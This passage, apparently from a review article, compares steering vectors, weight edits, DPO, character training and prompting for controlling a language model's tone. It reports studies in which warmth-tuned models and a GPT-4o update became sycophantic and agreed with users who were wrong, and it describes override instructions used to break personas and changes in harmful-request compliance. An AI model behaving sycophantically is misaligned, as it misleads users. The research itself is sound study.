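Steering after the feed-forward network avoids this obstacle because the operator can add any vector directly to the output. The module must still compute that vector from its input, however. A module placed right after the network receives only the network's output y, whereas one placed after the whole layer receives h + y, which includes the contributions of attention and earlier layers. In the small Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the feed-forward output was only 40 to 70 percent as large as the layer's total output. Adila and Cooper give an extreme case in which W is all zeros. Then y is zero for every token, so a module that receives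 only y can only add the same vector to every token, while one that receives h + y can still respond to the text.

This advantage disappears for an ordinary style vector. Adding αv to y and then adding h gives the same total as adding αv to h + y, so an operator has no reason to prefer either place within the layer. The choice does matter for modules that compute their own correction.

Even a steering module placed after the whole layer can't do everything fine-tuning can. Adila and colleagues prove this for a layer that computes x + W F(x), where F is the fixed inner part of the feed-forward network. Fine-tuning W changes only the second term, while steering multiplies the whole sum by a matrix and so changes both terms together.

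Their example works with single numbers. Let W = 1, and let F(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Function | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | x + F(x) | 4 | −2 |
| Fine-tuning W | x + 2F(x) | 6 | −2 |
| Steering | 2(x + F(x)) | 8 | −4 |
| Both | 2(x + ½F(x)) | 6 | −4 |

Fine-tuning W cannot change the output for x = −2, which stays at −2. Steering can change that output, but only by scaling the output for x = 2 by the same factor. Getting 6 and −4 therefore requires both methods. The proof concerns one layer and holds F fixed. Fine-tuning a real model also changes F and the inputs from earlier layers, so it is less restricted than the example suggests.

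Adila and colleagues also trained both kinds of change together. At first the two modules learned almost the same directions, and combining them brought little benefit. The researchers then forced the modules to use directions at right angles to each other. Across three models and three tasks, this version beat every alternative in three of the nine cases and tied for best in two, so the additional functions that exist in theory only sometimes helped in practice.

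### How close steering comes to fine-tuning in accuracy

Adila and colleagues tested a module of rank 8 after every layer in four models of one to eight billion parameters. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with only about 0.04 percent as many trained parameters. The benchmarks covered yes-or-no questions, common sense, school science, mathematics and operations on nested lists. The result shows that a small module can learn a task, but it doesn't show whether the module can control style, because the benchmarks test for correct answers, which a model can give in any tone.

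LoRA, with about ten times as many trained parameters as the module, scored 2.2 and 1.7 points below full fine-tuning in the two smallest models and slightly above it in the four- and eight-billion-parameter models. The module's advantage over LoRA was therefore clearest in the smallest models, which are furthest in size from the systems most people use.

A version with one constant vector per layer is closer to a style vector. It trained at most 0.003 percent of the parameters, and its average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. The gap varied widely between tasks. In Qwen3-4B, constant vectors came within a point of full fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions but fell 11.8 points short on the nested lists, where the right answer depends on combining many parts of the input. Tone seems to require less of this, so constant vectors may lose less accuracy on style than on lists.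 This is a guess, because the study did not measure style.

One experiment did test open-ended writing. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions with answers, then had a judge compare its responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for length. The model won 11.5 percent of comparisons after full fine-tuning, 11.3 percent with the best steering module and 10.5 percent with LoRA of the same rank as in the benchmark tests. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the gap between full fine-tuning and steering is too small to show which is better. The experiment also measured overall preference, which mixes tone with helpfulness and accuracy.

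### Form and estimator

Comparisons between steering and fine-tuning usually vary both the form of the change, such as a constant vector or a LoRA module, and the estimator, which is the procedure that finds the numbers for that form. Hewitt cites a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, for the claim that vectors found by gradient descent steer better than differences of means and preserve more of the text's quality.

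The same estimator can fill different forms, and the same form can take numbers from different estimators.

| Form | Found by averaging activations | Found by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | Persona vectors | BiPO and RePS vectors |
| Weight change along one direction | Xu and Sheng's edit | LoRA of rank one |

Both the form of the change and the method used to find it affect the result. On AxBench, RePS vectors scored far higher than differences of means, although both are constant vectors. Adila and colleagues trained constant vectors and larger modules by gradient descent, and the vectors did worse. If a DPO-trained model beats a persona vector at some style, the cause could be the vector's small size, the averaging that produced it, or the different examples. A fairer test of the form would be to train a vector on the same preference pairs as the DPO model.

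The estimator may also affect what the strength α means. Hewitt used gradient descent to find one direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, including negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated third one. Hewitt optimized these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show what h + αv allows, but not how a typical formality vector behaves. Hewitt rejects the possible objection that trained vectors are less natural than averaged ones, arguing that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object.

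### Methods that cross the line

Representation tuning, which Christopher Ackerman described in 2024, first extracts an averaged direction for a trait, such as honesty, from the model's activations. It then fine-tunes the weights by gradient descent, adding to the usual loss on the text a term that decreases as the activations align with that direction. The finished model needs no steering software.

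*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026) applies the subtraction to the model's weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction in weight space, which the operator can add to the model or subtract from it. In tests that included reducing sycophancy, weight steering often generalized further beyond the training examples than activation steering did before the model's general abilities declined. Finding the direction requires training two models, which takes far more compute than averaging activations.

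In the most widely discussed case, from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics without training it (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). Astra edited 0.016 percent of the small model's weights, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The researchers presented this as a new way of optimizing networks, in which a language model reasons about what the weights compute and changes them directly.

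Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through the edit step by step. The small model tended to get stuck repeating the same few lines, and 93 percent of its answers on MATH-500 hit the length limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model and took a difference of means at one layer, scaled to a vector u of length 1. It then changed columns of the output matrix W in two layers. If wⱼ is one of these columns, the new column is

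wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

This is Xu and Sheng's edit with a minus sign, applied only to selected columns. Astra chose 64 columns in each layer and set α to 6. A column that used to contribute 1 along the looping direction now contributes −5, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever it is active.

Barry shows that the edit adds (c · m)u to the residual stream at each token, where c holds one number for each edited column and zeros elsewhere. Suppose c = (−2, 0). A token in a loop might have m = (3, 1), which gives a strong correction of −6u, while a token in productive reasoning might have m = (0.1, 4), which gives only −0.2u.

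Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, describing the edit as context-dependent steering along a fixed direction. They argue that Astra behaved like a clever researcher using known techniques. They do not dispute that the edit worked, and they improved on it by keeping Astra's direction and training the vector that sets the strength. Barry instead found this vector, c, by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under constraints. The constraints required a large push on looping tokens and a small one on productive tokens. The resulting edit matched Astra's results on two mathematics tests while changing an eighth as many weights.

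Astra's choice of examples seems to have improved the direction. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own output. The difference was smaller in Barry's tests, where the model scored 69.6 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with Astra's direction and 65.4 percent with a direction taken from its own output. Astra's texts may have worked better because it wrote them in matched pairs.

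Breaking a loop is easier to check than changing a tone. The gain also depended on an unusual weakness in one very small model, where the edit removed an obstacle to an ability the model already had. Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M's performance in mathematics, as that model rarely loops.

### What does distinguish the methods

An operator can learn more about what a change to a model does by asking how many directions the change can take, whether it depends on the input, which data determined it, and how to undo it. Knowing whether the change is stored in the weights or made during generation helps much less.

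Input dependence matters most when the right tone varies between replies. A constant warmth vector adds the same shift to the activations for a reply about a bereavement as for one about a bank balance, although later layers may respond differently to the two. A LoRA module can learn to make the first reply warmer and leave the second unchanged, if its training examples show that difference. A bank that wants every reply to be formal needs this flexibility less.

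The number of directions limits what a change can learn, and within that limit the result depends on the data. More directions leave more room for unintended habits in the examples, such as a favourite opening phrase. A single direction can also pick up unintended habits, as with the vector that combined formality with length. Developers can't infer much about what a change has learned from the name of the method. Two LoRA modules of identical size can make a model warmer or more sycophantic, depending on which replies the developer marked as better.

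The software can stop adding a steering vector at any token. An operator can also detach a LoRA module, or subtract BA if the weights already include it. Xu and Sheng's amplification is reversible too, if the operator knows r and α. At α = 1.2, dividing the part along r by 2.2 turns (1.1, 2) back into (0.5, 2). Complete suppression, with a minus sign and α = 1, can't be reversed from the edited weights because it turns both (0.5, 2) and (0, 2) into (0, 2). The operator then needs a copy of the old weights, as after full fine-tuning.

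## Steering measured against preference tuning

Preference tuning needs pairs of replies with one marked as better. To give a refund assistant a warm tone, a developer could collect customers' questions, get a warm and a curt reply to each, and mark the warm one as better.

### The DPO loss

Older methods learned from such pairs in two stages. Developers first trained a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both stages with a single loss. For a prompt x, a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻, it is

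L = −log σ( β log[p_θ(r⁺|x) / p_ref(r⁺|x)] − β log[p_θ(r⁻|x) / p_ref(r⁻|x)] )

Here p_θ(r|x) is the probability of reply r to prompt x under the model being trained, which has weights θ. The reference model, p_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The function σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far training may move the model from the reference. Training minimizes the average of L over all the pairs. BiPO adapts this loss to steering vectors, with σ and β defined the same way.

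The loss follows from the older two-stage method. Let R(x, r) be the reward for reply r to prompt x. If β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best possible model is

p*(r|x) = p_ref(r|x) exp(R(x, r)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a warm reply earns one point more than a curt one. The best model then multiplies the odds of the warm reply over the curt one by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore permits a large change.

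Solving this equation for the reward gives

R(x, r) = β log[p*(r|x) / p_ref(r|x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues assume that people prefer r⁺ to r⁻ with probability σ(R(x, r⁺) − R(x, r⁻)), which is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice. Z(x) cancels in the subtraction because both replies answer the same prompt. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses the language model's own probabilities instead.

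Each training step makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable. The step is scaled by a weight that depends on how well the model already ranks the pair. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a warm reply 1,000 times more probable and the curt one 1,000 times less probable. The weight falls to 0.20, so the pair has less influence on further training. If training had instead made the curt reply 1,000 times more probable and the warm one 1,000 times less probable, the weight would be 0.80. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

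Each comparison in DPO is tied to a prompt, so a model can learn when to use a style as well as how. A constant steering vector can't teach this. But if the warm reply is preferred in every comparison, the DPO loss rewards warmth on every prompt. The model may still learn to vary its warmth if the preferred replies differ in how warm they are, or it may keep some of the restraint it had before training.

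### Eight styles in Llama-3-8B

Xu and Sheng's weight edit amplifies the part of a layer's output that lies along a style direction. They compared it with DPO and with system prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. For DPO, they trained a separate model for each style on 10,000 samples that GPT-4 generated.

An LLM judge then checked each of the models' replies to 320 ordinary prompts for the requested style and rated its quality from 1 to 10, with a GPT-4 answer as the standard for a 10. The table gives the averages over the eight styles.

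| Method | Share of replies in the style | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.89 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 7.62 |
| DPO | 0.82 | 7.71 |
| Weight edit, α = 1.0 | 0.45 | 5.23 |
| Weight edit, tuned α | 0.95 | 7.13 |
| Weight edit, then DPO | 0.96 | 7.95 |

The tuned edit produced the style more often than DPO, but its replies scored 0.58 points lower for quality. Xu and Sheng attribute the difference in adherence to DPO models applying a style selectively and often returning to a neutral tone in sensitive or unfamiliar situations. This could be an advantage, for example when a user asks a model trained to rap about their medical results. But the judge counts a neutral reply as a failure even when neutrality was the better choice, so DPO's score of 0.82 could reflect appropriate restraint or insufficient training. Selective use is also harder to defend for some styles, since an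 operator who asks for French, for example, presumably wants it in every reply.

The quality scores may favour DPO. GPT-4 generated the training samples and the reference answers, and a model from the same family judged the outputs, so a DPO model could gain points for resembling GPT-4. The quality rating is also hard to interpret for the concise style, because it covers both level of detail and adherence to the style, which limits answers to 50 words.

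Xu and Sheng claim that the edit matches system prompts in quality and produces "substantially higher style adherence", but their table shows higher adherence only for mixed styles. There, the system prompt scored 0.75, compared with 0.95 for an edit combining pessimistic and poetic styles and 0.92 for one combining emojis and poetry. For single styles, the system prompt did better on both measures. The mixed-style results are still striking, given how badly Subbiah and colleagues' vectors combined. However, the judge was lenient, because it was told to answer "no" only when a reply clearly lacked the style.

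In the table, quality fell from the original model's 7.89 to 5.23 when α was 1.0. This is hard to explain because the best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so an edit with α = 1.0 is slightly weaker and should leave quality closer to the original. The paper attributes the drop to poor scaling but doesn't explain why a weaker edit would do more damage.

Applying the edit and then DPO gave the highest quality in the table and almost the highest adherence. Perhaps the edit supplied the style and DPO repaired the damage to the text. However, this combination requires training, so it loses the edit's main practical advantage.

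Xu and Sheng also tested the edited models on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In Llama, six scores fell by less than a point, but the score fell by 3.4 points, from 59.05 to 55.64, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the TruthfulQA score also fell by 3.4 points, from 60.17 to 56.81, while the other scores fell by at most 1.2 points. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes models slightly more likely to state unverified claims with confidence. They did not run these benchmarks on the DPO models, so their results don't show which method lowers accuracy more.

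### Training a whole character

Some developers want a model to have a character with a consistent manner and outlook, not just a single style. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to have such a character but have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released an open version of this training in *Open Character Training* (2025) and compared it with steering and prompting. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant and loving ones.

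A persona starts as a list of about ten first-person statements. One for the humorous persona is about finding "thoughtful ways to introduce levity", even on serious subjects. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions in character with the list in its system prompt, and the small model answers the same questions without the list. In DPO, the larger model's answers serve as the preferred examples and the small model's as the rejected ones. The training examples leave out the list, so the small model learns to adopt the character without instructions.

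The in-character answer is the preferred one in every pair, so these pairs don't teach the model when to drop the character. They can still teach it to adapt the character to the question, since the larger model can express the same character differently in different answers.

In the next stage, the tuned model writes 10,000 reflections on itself for each persona, such as diary entries and biographies, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these texts with the ordinary language-modelling loss, to teach it details of the character that the original list left out.

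For comparison, Maiya and colleagues also steered the same models. Each steering vector was the first principal component of the differences in activations between in-character and ordinary answers, and they added it across the middle three-quarters of the layers. They set the strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They count this manual tuning as a drawback of steering, but it also weakens the comparison, because a systematic search with a minimum coherence score might have found better settings.

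The researchers then tried to make the models drop their characters by adding one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, for example telling the model to ignore earlier stylistic instructions and respond normally. A classifier predicted which of the 11 personas each reply came from. The models with the full character training kept their characters best on average, while those with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the characters well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

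Steering can survive such instructions, probably because a user's message does not switch off the vector. This may suit a bank that wants its assistant to stay formal whatever customers type, but a user who asks a sarcastic assistant to be serious for a moment should probably get a serious answer. The test counts persistence as success in both cases.

Another test shows how much of this persistence came from the self-written material. The original model answered a question in its usual voice, and then a tuned model received the message "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the tuned model's reply, where 1 is perfect.

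| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written material | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The models trained only with DPO picked up the ordinary tone of the previous answer more often than those trained with the full method, so preference tuning alone produced a less durable character. This test did not include steering.

They also had a judge compare pairs of replies for coherence, and discarded any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the pair. The next table shows how often the judge preferred the model with full character training.

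| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

In one example of steering going wrong, a user asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money. The steered Llama gave a sarcastic reply partly in capital letters, with dozens of words joined by hyphens. The preference-tuned version was also sarcastic, but its sentences made sense.

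GLM 4.5 Air judged these comparisons and also wrote the preferred answers for DPO, so it may have favoured models that had learned to write like it. Such a bias can't explain the whole result, because the DPO-only models had learned from the same answers and still lost to the full method. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges may make their evaluation circular and recommend adding human raters.

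Judges in both studies thus found the tuned models' replies better in quality than those of steered or edited models. On consistency, DPO produced the style less often than Xu and Sheng's edit, but Maiya and colleagues' trained models kept their character better than steered ones. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different methods. Xu and Sheng used ordinary prompts, while Maiya and colleagues used prompts designed to break the character, added a second stage of training and used a different kind of steering. Both comparisons cover only models of four to eight billion parameters, so neither establishes which method would be better in a leading commercial model.

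### When training changes more than the tone

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training barely affects general ability, except with a persona designed to mislead users. But in their table, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with the "flourishing" persona, which is supposed to tell hard truths candidly. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain drops of about seven points.

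The effect varied between models. With the same two personas, Llama's score fell by 0.5 and 3.0 points, while Gemma's rose by 2.7 and 0.6. Qwen also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The training evidently changed more than Qwen's style, but not always for the worse.

The researchers also measured how character training changed the models' preferences among about 150 traits. They offered a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge identify the choice from the reply. Training with the loving persona made the three models' rankings of the traits much more alike, raising their average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also avoided traits opposed to the persona, although the list of statements described only the wanted behaviour.

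Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied the side effects of one tone in detail. Their article in *Nature* is the final version of a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of good replies without rejected alternatives, so the study does not test DPO.

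The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbots' 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. They instructed GPT-4o to keep the meaning and factual accuracy unchanged, and checked a random sample of 50 replies. They trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the tuned models sounded warmer.

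The warm models made more factual errors than the original models. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on a test of conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia, and by 7.4 points overall. The article's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user expressed sadness, the difference between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

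Warm models were also more likely to agree with users who were wrong, which is a change in conduct as well as style. When a question included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from an 8.6-point drop in general knowledge for the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these tests would have missed most of the problem.

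To check whether any fine-tuning would have caused the same errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so something about warmth seems to cause the errors. One possible reason is that people who write warmly often avoid contradicting others, and a model learns both habits together from human text. But the researchers point out that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways.

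A system prompt asking for warmth also reduced accuracy, though less and less consistently, so replacing fine-tuning with another method of control may not avoid the problem. The study did not test steering, but a warmth vector could also reduce accuracy, especially as earlier work found vectors for warmth and sycophancy hard to separate. An operator can check for this by asking the steered model factual questions that include a false belief and a sad remark.

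### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a similar problem in a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update was meant to improve the model's default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

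OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more detailed account. The company trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals combined. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

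OpenAI did not describe this as DPO, but the same risk applies to DPO. Both methods make a model more likely to write what raters prefer, whatever their reason. If users give a thumbs-up to pleasant replies and to replies that agree with them, training rewards both pleasantness and agreement. A developer who wants only pleasantness has to collect examples in which the preferred reply is pleasant but disagrees with the user.

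OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company has since said it would add such tests and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

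### Steering during training

Developers can also combine steering with fine-tuning to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, they add the trait's vector to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine because the model receives a dose of the trait the developers want to prevent.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a model needs a shift of 3 along the sycophancy vector to fit some training data. Without steering, the weights learn the whole shift. If the developer adds the vector at a strength of 2 during training, the weights learn only the remaining 1. Removing the vector after training then leaves a model with a shift of 1 instead of 3. At a strength of 5, the weights would learn a shift of −2, and the finished model would be less sycophantic than the original. Real training is less exact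 than this, because a network can fit the same data in many ways.

Anthropic's researchers tested the method on data that induced evil, sycophancy or hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Training on a dataset of wrong answers to mathematics problems increased all three traits. Subtracting the persona vectors after training reduced the traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preventative steering limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

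Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, applied the method while teaching a model new facts. They expected such training to encourage hallucination, because the model has no prior reason to state either a new fact or an invented one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended, with 20 question-and-answer versions of each. They then tested it with reworded questions about those facts.

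| Method | Strength needed | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 6% |
| Fine-tuning only | – | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then subtracting the hallucination vector | 2.0 | 37% |
| Fine-tuning with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Both steering methods brought hallucination back to its original level at the strengths shown. Preventative steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points, compared with 56 for steering afterwards. It also preserved the model's MMLU score.

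Chen and Arditi next tried the method on correct medical answers, which do not induce the unwanted traits. The model's existing sycophancy and hallucination scores fell to about zero, and its MMLU score barely changed. This fits the simplified example, where the weights learn to offset a push the data did not require.

The same approach might help a developer who wants a warm assistant that still corrects its users. The developer could tune the model on warm replies while adding a sycophancy vector. But if that vector also contains warmth, it would supply some of the wanted tone during training, and the model would lack that warmth once the vector was removed. None of these experiments trained a model for warmth, so it is uncertain whether the method would solve the problem Ibrahim and colleagues found.

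Tang, Murillo and colleagues got weaker results in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on data that induced sycophancy or hallucination, which raised trait expression to between 89 and 100 percent. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy was still 28 percent in Llama, 60 percent in the smaller Qwen and 76 percent in the larger one. Hallucination stayed at 70 percent or above in all three. They steered at only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may explain part of the difference. Their training data also targeted the traits directly, which may have made them harder to prevent.

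Coherence and MMLU scores stayed nearly constant, but the models' refusals changed. With the hallucination vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench fell from 61 to 22 percent in Llama and from 72 to 4 percent in the smaller Qwen. Much of this drop may have reversed damage from the training data, which seems to have weakened refusals on its own. With the sycophancy vector, the HarmBench share rose from 8 to 12 percent in Llama. It did not change in the larger Qwen, but compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark rose from 42 to 59 percent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes could be chance. Even so, a developer who checked only the target trait, coherence and MMLU would have missed changes as large as Llama's drop with the hallucination vector.

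## Steering measured against prompting

An operator can ask for warmth in one sentence of a system prompt, whereas steering requires extracting a vector and having access to activations. But Xu and Sheng, who edit weights along a style direction, argue that system prompts take up part of the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), give only coarse control over how strong a style is, and do not reliably keep it consistent in long conversations. A steering vector adds no text, lets the operator set the strength to any number, and applies in the same way to every reply. In two of the three models Maiya and colleagues tested, steered personas also persisted better than prompted ones after requests to drop them.

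Adjusting the steering strength can vary a character's tone, within limits. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) describes steering through a single neuron to make a character cooler or warmer from one turn to the next. Across 24 planned switches, three raters saw the character move in the planned direction 21, 19 and 18 times, compared with 7, 9 and 8 times when a random neuron was steered on the same schedule. The warm turns were only about as warm as unsteered replies, which were already enthusiastic, so steering cooled the character and then restored its usual manner. Prompts can also set levels, as Labroo and colleagues showed with five degrees of humour. Steering allows finer steps, but these are useful only if readers can notice the style and the replies stay good.

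### The AxBench ranking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on hundreds of concepts in Gemma-2 models of two and nine billion parameters. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and an automatic process labels it in words. The researchers sampled 500 of these labels as concepts for each of two layers in each model. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses for contrast.

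The researchers then tested how well each method worked the concept into answers to ten general instructions. For steering, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction for each concept and placed that instruction before the request. As in the RePS comparison, the overall score is the harmonic mean of a judge's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

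The table averages the scores over the two layers of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Low-rank ReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Vector trained only to produce the concept | 0.04 | 0.02 |

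Prompting and low-rank ReFT tied in the smaller model, but only prompting improved much in the larger one. Larger models may follow instructions better, in which case prompting would have an even bigger lead in commercial systems. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The sparse-autoencoder features did badly even when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered poorly, another case in which detecting a concept in a model's activations was easier than steering the model toward it.

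The result in the last row reflects how the researchers trained the vector as much as what a vector can do. In the later RePS study, vectors trained with the same kind of language-modelling loss did far better. RePS vectors beat the prompt at one layer of the smaller model, 0.756 to 0.698, but lost to it in the larger model. So prompting outperformed steering in early 2025 partly because the methods for training vectors were immature.

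The choice of concepts also matters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Formality, which an operator might want in an assistant, is much less specific than a particular word.

### From a general style to an exact phrase

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied this specificity in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features, with three levels of eight concepts in each domain. The first level gives a general intent, the second a way of carrying it out, and the third an exact word or phrase.

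| Domain | General intent | Manner | Exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | Autonomy | Describe choices as self-directed | Include "self-authored" |
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Use celebratory emphasis | Include "hooray" |
| Language features | More redundancy | Paraphrase immediately | Include "(i.e.," |

A language model wrote 70 training questions and 30 test questions for each concept, then reworded them so they would not hint at the concept. Each question came with two answers, one that fits the concept and one that does not, worded as similarly as possible otherwise. GPT-4.1-mini scored the tested models' replies from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is again the harmonic mean of the three scores.

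The next table shows that score averaged over the three domains. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a three-shot prompt adds three pairs of example answers.

| Model and level | Unsteered | Zero-shot prompt | Three-shot prompt | Difference of means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, intent | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B, manner | 1.18 | 3.21 | 3.22 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
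| Gemma-2-9B, phrase | 0.07 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, intent | 0.83 | 2.75 | 3.08 | 2.69 | 2.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, manner | 0.92 | 2.84 | 3.36 | 2.70 | 2.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, phrase | 0.06 | 3.11 | 3.27 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, intent | 0.94 | 2.85 | 3.33 | 2.68 | 2.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, manner | 0.96 | 3.12 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, phrase | 0.07 | 2.72 | 3.21 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

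For a general intent, steering roughly matched a zero-shot prompt. In all three models, difference-of-means vectors scored higher than that prompt on personality and language features but lower on sentiment. However, the vectors benefited from 70 training examples per concept and a strength tuned on separate questions. With three examples in the prompt, prompting clearly outperformed steering in Qwen and Llama.

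At the phrase level, difference of means barely improved on the unsteered model. Xu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength often damaged the replies without producing the target phrase. They suggest that more specific targets require deeper processing, but the way steering works offers a more concrete explanation.

First, averaging weakens the signal. Suppose two 100-token answers are identical except that one contains "hooray". If the vector is an average over whole answers, it comes mostly from tokens that the two answers share. Second, the difference at "hooray" reflects the state of a model that has just read the word, while steering requires the state of a model about to write it.

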